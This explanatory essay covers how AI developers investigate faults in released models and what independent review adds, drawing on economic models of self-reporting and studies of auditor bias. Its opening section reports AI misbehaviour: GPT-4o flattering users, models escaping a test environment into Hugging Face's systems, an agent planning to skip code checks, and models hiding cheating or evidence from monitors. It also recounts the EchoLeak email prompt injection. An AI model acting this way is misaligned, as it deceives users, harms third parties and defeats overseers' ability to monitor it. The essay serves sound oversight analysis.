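# How AI developers audit their own released models after faults appear, and what independent review changes

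## What a developer does when a released model proves flawed

Companies that build AI language models keep changing them after release, and when a change goes wrong, the company is usually the first to investigate. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT‑4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. The rollout began on a Thursday. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about a day.

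OpenAI's inquiry into that release was a self-audit, meaning a developer's investigation of a model it built. It began after a fault had appeared. No standard procedure exists for this work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. (An incident is an event in which a model caused harm, or acted against its instructions in a way that could have caused harm.) The work still falls into seven steps: detect the fault, contain it, search for other instances, find the cause, judge the severity, correct it and tell others. Developers need not follow that order, though OpenAI did contain the flattery before it could explain it.

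### The seven steps

The faults a developer detects depend on what it chooses to monitor. Before the April launch, OpenAI's tests and a small user trial gave good results, but none of the tests that a new version had to pass measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the company launched it anyway. Public complaints then did much to expose the fault, and OpenAI rolled the model back after widespread reports of excessive praise, even for delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). Still, the company is better placed than any one user to tell a few odd replies from a change in the model, because it sees everyone's conversations.

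Outsiders sometimes notice a fault before the developer does. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test environment that the company had built and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team spotted suspicious activity. Once a model is released, the developer has far more traffic to monitor than in a test, and privacy terms restrict what staff may read.

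A developer can contain a fault by changing the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), switching off a feature or rolling the model back. Acting too quickly can cause new problems, which is partly why OpenAI spread its rollback over a day. These measures work only while the model runs on the developer's own servers, because nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

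The *search for other instances* uses transcripts. A transcript is the stored record of one model run: the inputs, the model's written reasoning, its actions (such as a web search or a command on a computer) and its outputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds to this list the logs of the surrounding software, the exact model version and the time of each event. A person who complains in public typically has only a screenshot, while the developer has the other records and decides how far back to look, in which products and for what.

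The search can cover only the records a developer still has. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing. A company also runs many models at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists preview builds for partners, versions tuned for single customers, internal research models, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A clean result for the best-known model may be accurate but mislead people about the others, and outsiders cannot tell how many others there are. The records may also become less dependable. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for severe risks, warned in October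 2026 that such systems could cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their logging tools as they protect other critical security equipment.

To *find the cause*, an investigator can look in three places, according to Ezell and colleagues: the system (its training data, learning method, standing instructions or surrounding software), the context (an unclear task, or a web page with hidden malicious commands), and errors during the run, such as an instruction that the model overlooked. A good transcript will often show whether the context or an error during the run was the cause. To examine the system, an investigator needs the training data, a log of changes between versions, the staff who made the changes, and older or unreleased models for comparison. Only the developer has these, and it alone decides when it has looked long enough. METR proposed in July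 2026 that independent researchers lead or closely review such inquiries after the worst incidents. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The severity of a fault depends on how many people it reached, how badly it hurt them, and the scale the company applies. Before April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress and seldom to stop a launch. Afterwards it promised to treat such faults, and faults of personality, as reasons to block one. The same flattery therefore rated as minor one month and serious the next. METR also wants investigators to ask whether a misbehaving model took steps to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further under other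 conditions. To answer the second question, someone has to run the model again in similar situations, because the record of the incident alone isn't enough.

After a rollback, the developer must still choose what to change in its training and tests, because the rollback does not correct the process that produced the fault. OpenAI added checks for flattery to its launch process. It can be very hard for outsiders to tell whether a repair is adequate, as the EchoLeak weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant customers were already using, illustrates. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot give away confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues point out that Microsoft's public notices leave out the logs, the model's reasoning and the record of changes to its defences, which an outsider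 would need to judge the fix.

Last, the developer decides whom to tell, when, and how much to disclose. It may write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, why, and what will change. OpenAI wrote two within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the fault to too much attention to short-term user feedback, while the longer version of 2 May attributed it to several training changes in combination. Readers can check a postmortem against the model's system card, if there is one. This is a document the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. OpenAI writes system cards for big launches, but it had expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards vary a good deal in what they disclose about outside testers and often omit the methods.

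### Why a model's fault is harder to settle than a software bug

The software developer and commentator Simon Willison (2025) praised OpenAI's longer account, writing that it reminded him of a good postmortem for a service outage, except that the fault was a bug in an AI's personality. An engineer can usually reproduce an ordinary software bug, trace it to a line of code, change the line and run the test again, but each of these steps is less certain with a language model.

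A model picks each piece of its reply partly at random from likely continuations, so the same question can bring nine sound answers and then a bad one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that small differences in wording or test set-up can also shift results considerably. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a developer who runs 1,000 independent test conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000), and would need about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience in April 2025 at 500 million people a week. At one conversation each, that fault would appear 50,000 times a week. Checking a repair has the same problem, since 1,000 clean tests rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only fault rates above roughly 3 in 1,000.

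The cause may also lie in training, where there is no faulty line to find. In reinforcement learning, one stage of training, the model writes replies, a set of signals scores them, and the training process adjusts the model towards replies that score well. OpenAI had added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and its account includes no experiment to support it. A proper test would train a version of the model with each combination of the changes. OpenAI named three changes "among others", and three alone would require eight versions. METR recommends a simpler test, which is to remove part of the training data and observe what happens to the behaviour.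 It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

Developers can also read the model's own stated reasons. Many current models write a chain of thought, text in which they work through a task before they act or answer, and it can be very revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which one of OpenAI's agents (models that act through tools such as browsers) wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But the chain of thought does not always show what drives the behaviour, and if developers penalise a model in training for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating but stop writing about it. Investigators should therefore treat a stated motive as a lead, and test it by changing the circumstances and running the model again. Outsiders are again at a disadvantage, because complaints and public incident databases usually lack the chain of thought.

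### Who investigates, and what makes an investigator independent

People other than the team that built a model can examine it. Some companies have an internal audit unit, a standing group that checks other units and reports to the board. It can question a product team without answering to that team's managers, but it is still part of the company, and Brundage and colleagues think such units are not independent enough to give credible assurance on their own. A developer can also bring in outside reviewers, who see what their agreement with the company allows. An investigator with legal powers can demand records and testimony without the company's consent.

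Four questions separate these arrangements better than the word "independent" does: who chooses the investigator, who pays, who controls access, and who controls publication.

| | Chooses | Pays | Controls access | Controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | Developer's managers | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Internal audit | Developer's board or managers | Developer | Developer, under the board's rules | Developer |
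| Reviewer engaged by the developer | Developer | Often the developer, sometimes donors | Developer, by agreement | Depends on the contract |
| Investigator with legal powers | Public authority | Usually the state | The law | Public authority, within secrecy rules |

Many reviews regarded as external are partly controlled by the developer. Ziosi and colleagues draw on studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. A developer may hold only some of these four controls, so a reviewer may be independent in some respects but not others.

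METR shows how a reviewer can depend on AI companies without taking their money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. But it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and it needs the companies' permission to see anything confidential. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered models inside several companies. METR took a strong position on publication, sending participants a draft a week beforehand as notice and not for approval. Yet the public text omitted some supporting detail without a note marking the omission, and METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected how it designed the exercise.

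After a fault, a reviewer's access determines which of the seven steps they can check. A reviewer who can only send inputs and read outputs may confirm that a fault exists, but cannot see the training data or the company's decisions. Ziosi and colleagues also cite evidence that such testing detects too few risks.

Fortune published an argument in August 2026 that no independent institution would have discovered that summer's hacking incidents, confirmed what happened or compelled the companies to disclose them. This is somewhat too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, because the company had called in the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The argument holds much better for a fault that leaves no outside victim with its own evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the developer still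 writes the first account.

### The dispute over self-audit

Developers have a good case for investigating a flawed model first, because they know the model, hold the data and can act within hours. After weighing public comments, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) granted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that a company's own assessment benefits from access to the relevant material. It also judged internal methods more mature than outside ones at the time. BSA, an industry group for software companies, told the agency that if firms had to publish their internal assessments, they would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems.

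A developer that audits its own release gains from finding it sound, because it can keep selling the product and avoid embarrassment and perhaps liability. NTIA concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to suffice, since companies may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about manufacturers that certify their own work. They also cite Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed despite having external auditors, which suggests that outside review is no guarantee either.

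Speed is only a limited argument for having developers audit their own models. It is decisive for containment, where a day's delay leaves a faulty model in use, but matters much less for finding the cause or judging the severity, which can go on for weeks after a rollback. Developers are also not always quick. The Decoder reported that at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour in the Hugging Face affair and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible.

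The GPT‑4o episode is some evidence that developers can audit themselves candidly, since OpenAI wrote that its decision to launch had been "the wrong call". But users had already seen the flattery and complained loudly, so the company could hardly have concluded otherwise. A fault that only the developer could see would be a harder test of its candour.

BSA's objection applies to publication but not to outside access. A company could let outsiders read everything and still keep most of it from the public. Brundage and colleagues propose roughly this arrangement, in which the board and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report, and everyone else would receive a summary or a redacted version. That might keep the internal search candid, but readers of the shorter version would have to trust whoever decided what to cut.

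## Economic models of searching for, reporting and fixing one's own flaws

BSA warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. Economists studied this incentive problem in other settings long before AI developers faced it. They modeled when an offender will confess to an authority, when a firm will check whether it has broken the rules, and what buyers conclude from a seller's silence. These theoretical papers derive what a self-interested party would do under stated assumptions, and they do not measure what companies did.

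### Owning up to a known offence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, first modeled an authority that cannot check everyone. It examines people with probability p, at a cost of c per examination, and anyone it catches pays a sanction s. A person will commit a harmful act only if the gain is at least the expected sanction, ps. Kaplow and Shavell then let offenders confess and pay a smaller sum, r, without being examined. An offender will confess whenever r is no greater than ps. For example, if the sanction is 100 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected sanction is 10, so an offender will confess if r is 10 or less.

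If the authority sets r equal to ps, the same people offend as before, because an offence costs them the same on average. But the authority saves pc for each person who confesses, because it no longer has to examine them. Confession also replaces a large, uncertain penalty with a small, certain one, which is a further gain if offenders dislike risk. The scheme can fail if confessions are expensive to process. If collecting a payment costs d, confession saves money only when pc exceeds (1 − p)d. If the authority examines one case in ten, an examination must cost more than nine times as much as collecting a payment. A weeks-long or months-long inquiry into an AI model would probably cost well over that.

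The reduction in penalty for confessing is s(1 − p), so it should be largest where the authority was least likely to find out. Someone who confesses before the police have any evidence should get a much larger reduction than someone who confesses when they have most of it. By this standard, OpenAI deserved only a modest reduction for admitting that GPT‑4o flattered people, since users had already noticed. A developer that disclosed a fault outsiders were unlikely to find would deserve to avoid most of the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual reductions were often too small to induce confession.

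They also extended the model to offences of varying seriousness, where an offender might admit to something minor to hide something worse. The authority should then examine people who report nothing most often, and never examine those who confess to the worst acts. Applied to AI, this would send outside reviewers first to the developers with the cleanest self-reports, which is roughly the opposite of investigating whoever has just announced a problem.

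This assumes that offenders know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell themselves listed ignorance among the reasons people fail to report, and gave the example of a firm that does not know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A developer is often in that position with a new model, and has to search for flaws before it can report them.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) models a firm that must investigate before it can fix anything. It introduces the model with the case of the Coors Brewing Company, which carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado. The review found that spilled beer was producing harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known of the violations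 without the company's review.

In the model, an investigation costs i and reveals the harm h the firm is doing and the cost c of fixing it. The regulator may discover an unfixed harm and impose a fine F. The probability of this is q if the firm has investigated and a lower q₀ if it has not, because an investigation leaves documents and gives staff something to report.

The regulator wants a firm that has investigated to fix every problem that costs less to fix than the harm it causes. So it sets the fine, F, such that the expected fine after an investigation, qF, equals the harm, h. But a firm that has not investigated is less likely to be caught, and expects to pay only q₀F, which is less than h. In one of Pfaff and Sanchirico's numerical examples, the chance of detection is 30 per cent after an investigation and 15 per cent without one. The fine would have to be about 3.3 times the harm,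 and a firm that did not investigate would expect to pay for only half the harm it caused.

Society gains from an investigation when

i ≤ Σ P(h)(h − c), summed over the harms worth fixing.

The firm investigates only when

i + Σ P(h)(q − q₀)F ≤ Σ P(h)(q₀F − c),

where the sum on the left covers harms not worth fixing and the sum on the right covers harms that are. P(h) is the probability of each harm.

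Both differences discourage the firm from investigating. On the left, it counts the extra fines it risks on harms that are too expensive to fix, where investigating only raises the chance of detection. On the right, it undervalues repairs, because each one saves the firm q₀F but saves society h. Public debate had focused on the extra fines and ignored the undervalued repairs. A negligence rule, under which a firm pays nothing for harms not worth fixing, solves only the problem of extra fines.

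Pfaff and Sanchirico's preferred solution is to charge firms that did not investigate a higher fine, so that the expected fine equals the harm either way. Regulators can seldom observe how hard a firm looked, so the paper proposes three substitutes. One is the way in which the violation came to light. Suppose that 70 per cent of the investigating firms that the regulator catches are caught through a revealing internal document, against 20 per cent of the others. The regulator can then fine firms less when such a document turns up. With the detection rates above, the fines that balance are one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times without. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its own probabilities require four-thirds.)

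A second substitute is to fine firms less for violations they disclose. The authors were wary of this because a firm might report minor harms to avoid inspection for a while and hide the serious ones. The third is an extra fine for any harm the firm would have fixed if it had looked. This punishes a firm for not knowing about a harm, whereas ordinary criminal rules punish it more heavily if it knew and did nothing.

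The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adopted its own policy in 1995. It waived the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of a violation if the firm found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 10 days, corrected it within 60, took steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperated with the agency. Repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm did not qualify. Many companies wanted more protection, and Pfaff and Sanchirico counted 21 states that had enacted some form of audit privilege. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) explains that such a privilege prevents opponents in a lawsuit from demanding the confidential documents from a regular audit programme, and courts from admitting them as evidence. Some states also offered immunity for harms that a firm discovered and corrected.

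According to *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, environmental groups objected that many of the legal protections for firms that audit themselves let polluters escape penalties. The objection is strong against blanket immunity, which makes it cheaper to pollute, but weaker against rewarding self-audits in general, since a regulator can offset the reward by raising fines on firms that don't audit themselves.

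### What buyers conclude from silence

Customers and investors can also punish a company, and they draw their own conclusions from its silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold anything from no apples to 100. The seller cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards, but it may say as little as it likes. If a box held three apples, the seller could truthfully say "at least three" and charge more than it could by saying nothing. Buyers who realize this take silence to mean the box is empty, and "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so it discloses everything, even if it has no competitors.

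Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal but not falsify them. Buyers assume the worst about anything he leaves out, so he leaves nothing out. Milgrom noted that this is demanding, because buyers must be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Similarly, Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples.

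Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has the information, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it protects a developer if outsiders don't know whether it looked for a flaw. Suppose that 30 per cent of new models have a certain flaw, that half of all developers look for it, and that those who look and find nothing announce the result with proof. If outsiders know that a particular developer looked, they can infer from its silence that its model is flawed. If they don't know, the silent group consists of the 50 per cent who never looked and the 15 per cent who looked and found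 the flaw. The chance that a silent developer's model is flawed is then 0.30/0.65, or about 46 per cent, which is higher than the 30 per cent for all new models but far from certainty. If nine developers in ten looked, the figure would be about 81 per cent. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye also showed that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to find out whether it has received information.

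An outside reviewer could therefore make silence more damaging to a developer just by confirming that the developer had searched for flaws and how large the search was, without publishing the findings. A developer that wanted to stay silent would have good reason to refuse to let a reviewer confirm this.

Milgrom also analysed the case where buyers can take in only a few of a salesman's data points. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those he reported. A developer with millions of transcripts can publish only a small fraction of them, so readers should treat published examples as a favourable selection even when every one is accurate.

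Grossman also considered cases where sellers cannot prove quality in advance but poor quality later causes a breakdown. In these cases a full warranty can replace disclosure, and buyers are right to distrust a seller who offers less. An AI developer could in principle promise to compensate customers for a specified fault, which would be easier to check than a claim to have searched carefully for faults. Both sides would have to agree on what counted as the fault, which is harder for a chatbot that flatters people than for a car that will not start.

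### A worked example

This illustration, again with invented numbers, combines the decisions to search, report and fix. A company's released model has a flaw with probability 0.3. Searching costs 1, always finds the flaw if it exists, and yields an engineering benefit of 2 because engineers learn things they can use elsewhere. Fixing and announcing the flaw costs 15. If the flaw remains, outsiders find it with probability 0.1, in which case the company loses 100.

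If the company does not look, its expected cost is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3. If it looks and stays silent, it also pays 1 for the search and gains 2 from it, so its expected cost is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. If it looks, fixes and announces, its expected cost is 1 − 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 3.5. The company therefore looks and stays silent. Once it has found the flaw, fixing and announcing it costs 15, more than the expected 10 from staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell's model makes the same comparison between r (here 15) and ps (here 0.1 × 100).

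If the company also faces a penalty of 100 for a known, unfixed flaw, it loses 200 when outsiders find a flaw it knew about. Looking and staying silent then costs 0.3 × 0.1 × 200 − 1 = 5. Repair is cheaper than silence, at 3.5, but not looking still costs only 3, so the company stops looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico's mechanism has the same effect without any penalty for knowledge. If the documents from a search raised the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.2, silence after a search would also cost 5.

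Either of two changes alters the outcome. The first removes the penalty and raises the probability of outside detection to 0.2, whether or not the company has looked for the flaw. The second keeps the penalty, leaves that probability at 0.1 and gives the company a credit of 5 for reporting the flaw itself.

| | Not looking | Looking and staying silent | Looking, fixing and announcing | The company's choice |
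|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | Looks, stays silent |
| Penalty of 100 for a known, unfixed flaw | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | Does not look |
| Detection at 0.2, no penalty | 6 | 5 | 3.5 | Looks and fixes |
| Penalty, with credit of 5 for self-reporting | 3 | 5 | 2 | Looks and fixes |

The penalty for knowledge helps when outsiders already have a reasonable chance of finding the flaw, but backfires at the 0.1 chance assumed here. Without the penalty, the company repairs the flaw only if the chance of outside detection exceeds 0.15, whereas a chance just under 0.12 is enough with it. The credit's effect depends on the penalty. Without the penalty, a credit of 5 would leave the company indifferent between repair and silence.

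Without the engineering benefit, the company no longer looks for flaws at the starting point, because not looking costs 3 and looking in silence costs 4. Better detection still leads it to look and fix, at a cost of 5.5 against 6 for not looking. The credit no longer leads it to look, because looking and fixing costs 4 and not looking costs 3. Outside detection therefore matters most for checks that protect outsiders but teach the company's engineers little.

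### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The least realistic assumption in the example is that a search always succeeds. Short tests usually miss rare faults, so a developer decides how hard to look as well as whether to. Suppose a shallow search costs as much as a thorough one and the company learns as much from it, but it finds the flaw only half the time, and the company fixes whatever it finds. Under the penalty, the company's expected cost is 1 − 2 + 0.15 × 15 + 0.15 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.75, which is lower than 3.5 for the thorough search and 3 for no search. The company would choose the shallow search, could truthfully say it had looked, and would miss half the flaws. This is close to what BSA predicted, and it is harder to detect than a refusal to look. A reviewer would have to ask how many transcripts the developer examined, from which products, and what it would have taken to find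 a rare fault.

Reputation probably makes developers more candid than the simplest models imply. Grossman assumed that buyers would never deal with the seller again, in order to give the seller the strongest motive to mislead them. AI developers have subscribers and business customers who can leave, and concealing a fault may hurt a developer more than the fault itself if it surfaces later. But developers can't count on customers being more lenient when they admit a fault. An announcement may earn praise, as OpenAI's longer account did from Willison, or weeks of hostile headlines, and a developer may stay silent simply because it can't predict the reaction.

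Competition should also help, since in Grossman's account good sellers disclose to stand apart from bad ones. But the number of faults a developer announces depends on both how many its models have and how hard it looked. Suppose two developers' models each have ten serious faults, and one developer finds and publishes six while the other finds and publishes one. A customer who compares the lists will prefer the second developer, which knows less about its product. While rivals disclose little, a developer that publishes more is alone in risking the loss of customers this way. Comparable figures on search effort would reduce the problem, but only if someone outside the companies could verify them.

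Legal privilege can encourage a company to search for flaws but weaken its incentive to repair them. If a company's lawyers direct a review, the company may be able to keep the findings out of court. This removes much of the paper trail that discouraged firms from searching in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model. But it may also prevent anyone from proving what the company knew. The penalty for a known flaw in the worked example would then have no effect, and the company would go back to searching and staying silent. Privilege also hides the evidence that a search took place, which makes silence safer, as Dye described. The case for privilege is therefore much stronger if a company can keep it only by repairing the flaws it finds or showing its findings to a reviewer.

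Pfaff and Sanchirico named whistle-blowing as one way an investigation raises the chance of detection. A self-audit of an AI model creates new potential witnesses, since an engineer who has seen the results may join a rival or talk to a reporter. If staff can reveal only what a formal search has found, the company has a reason to keep the search small or avoid it. If they may also reveal what they noticed in ordinary work, avoiding a search protects the company less. OpenAI's testers, for example, were uneasy before the GPT‑4o launch. Protection for staff who speak up should cover such early suspicions as well as the findings of completed reviews.

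The models are weakest when a flaw harms third parties. The regulator in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model can raise fines until the expected fine equals the harm, and Kaplow and Shavell assumed that an offender could pay a sanction at least as large as the harm. In the worked example, however, the company expects to lose 10 from an unfixed flaw whether the flaw does 20 or 2,000 of damage to other people. Repair costs 15, so the company leaves the flaw in place in both cases. Buyers may not correct this. Grossman's customers punish silence because they would have to live with a bad product, but a customer has much less reason to care about a fault that lets a model attack somebody else's computers. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents, but a duty to report known faults can also act like the penalty in the example and make it cheaper for a company not to look for them.

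Releasing a model gives its developer more reason to disclose faults, because customers may find them, whereas outsiders have little chance of finding a fault in a model that runs only inside the company. The economic models therefore predict more candour about conspicuous faults in public products than about rare faults or internal systems. They also assume that managers weigh the costs accurately, although people who judge their own decisions may be biased even when they mean to be honest.

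## Experiments and field studies on auditors and on people judging their own decisions

An auditor who files a wrong report may be lying or may sincerely believe it. The remedy depends on which, because stronger incentives for honesty may stop an auditor from lying, but a sincere auditor doesn't know that anything needs correcting. Researchers have studied both problems in pollution control, accounting and business investment, and one pair of audits followed AI products already on sale.

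### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring yearly audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured pollution on three visits a year and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors often cannot have taken all the measurements.

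*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half 52,500.

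Late in the second year the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants still under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as above the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

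The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, which would leave roughly one reading in 20 false. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules and not from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued, and readings for airborne particles still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

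Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at comparison plants. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air, and it occurred mainly at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about a tenth of the plants, and accurate reports might have achieved much less without that threat.

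The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests the payment helped, but no randomly chosen group went without it in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also thought the changes depended on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some re-checking.

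The Gujarat auditors were outsiders, so the trial bears more directly on outside reviews of AI than on self-audits. Re-checking could still work inside a company, where a second team could re-read a random fifth of the transcripts that investigators had marked as harmless. But two honest readers would probably disagree about whether a reply is manipulative more often than two competent chemists would disagree about a reading from the same chimney.

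### Auditors who believe their own reports

An auditor who makes up a reading knows it is false. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether a conflict of interest can also change what people privately believe. In their first experiment, 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

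That difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items differed too little to rule out chance. But the manipulation was weak, since nobody met a client or had to defend an opinion, and real clients might well influence auditors more. The participants also had good reason to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

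To test whether such a bias is sincere, the researchers ran two laboratory experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers in groups of four. Two people in each group negotiated the sale of a fictional company, and each had an adviser. The advisers first advised their clients on the price. They then estimated the company's value for only the experimenter to see, and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. This gave advisers who had only been exaggerating for their clients a reason to stop. Yet in the first experiment, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

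The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but greatly underestimated the effect. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were about $4.2 million below the panel's. In the other laboratory experiment, 57 per cent of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25 per cent were.

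The form of payment had no significant effect on the private estimates. Some advisers received a flat fee, some received a share of the client's gains, and some hoped that the client would give them more business. In the last experiment everyone received a flat fee, and sellers' advisers still valued the company at $16.5 million, against $11.3 million for buyers' advisers. Having met the client made no significant difference either. Both findings are weak evidence of no effect, because each experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six conditions and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

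Moore and colleagues argued that legal penalties are a poor remedy for a bias that people do not notice. This is plausible, but none of their participants faced a penalty, and the $3 reward for accuracy was small. They also considered whether advisers had merely wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given, in which case the advisers' private beliefs might not have changed. A professional who has signed a public report would probably feel more pressure to stay consistent.

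Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used the term "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* to describe how a conflict of interest affects professionals, who often do not realize how far it has compromised them. An AI safety team could refuse to falsify any result and still come to interpret ambiguous transcripts the way its employer would prefer.

The laboratory results are compatible with those from Gujarat, where the new system changed how auditors were paid and also ended each plant's power to choose its auditor. Pollution readings leave less room for sincere disagreement than disputed accounts do, so more of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate and could respond to incentives. A flat fee alone may improve audits much less when the severity of an AI fault is a matter of judgement.

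### Defending a decision already made

A developer that audits its own release has a further reason for bias, since it made the decision to launch. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two product divisions would receive $10 million, while others read that someone else had chosen. All of the students then learned how the divisions had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice and seen it turn out badly gave the chosen division about $13 million on average. The other three groups, who had not made the choice or had seen it turn out well, gave it average amounts between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

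Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they were responsible for starting it. If this applies to AI, managers who approved a launch might keep patching a flawed model when they should roll it back. But later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the exercise with 365 Polish speakers, about 50 per cent more people than Staw had. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect, but they found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it in writing. Białek and colleagues left this step out, considering it irrelevant to the theory and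 a possible source of confusion. The written justification may matter for AI companies, which often publish a case for a model's safety when they launch it.

The earlier attempts that Białek and colleagues reviewed were also inconsistent. One team found escalation in simulated management decisions, another found none in a marketing exercise, and a third found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw's result, using a preregistered plan. A tendency to defend one's own choices is plausible, but it isn't strong or general enough to assume that it biases a particular developer's self-audit.

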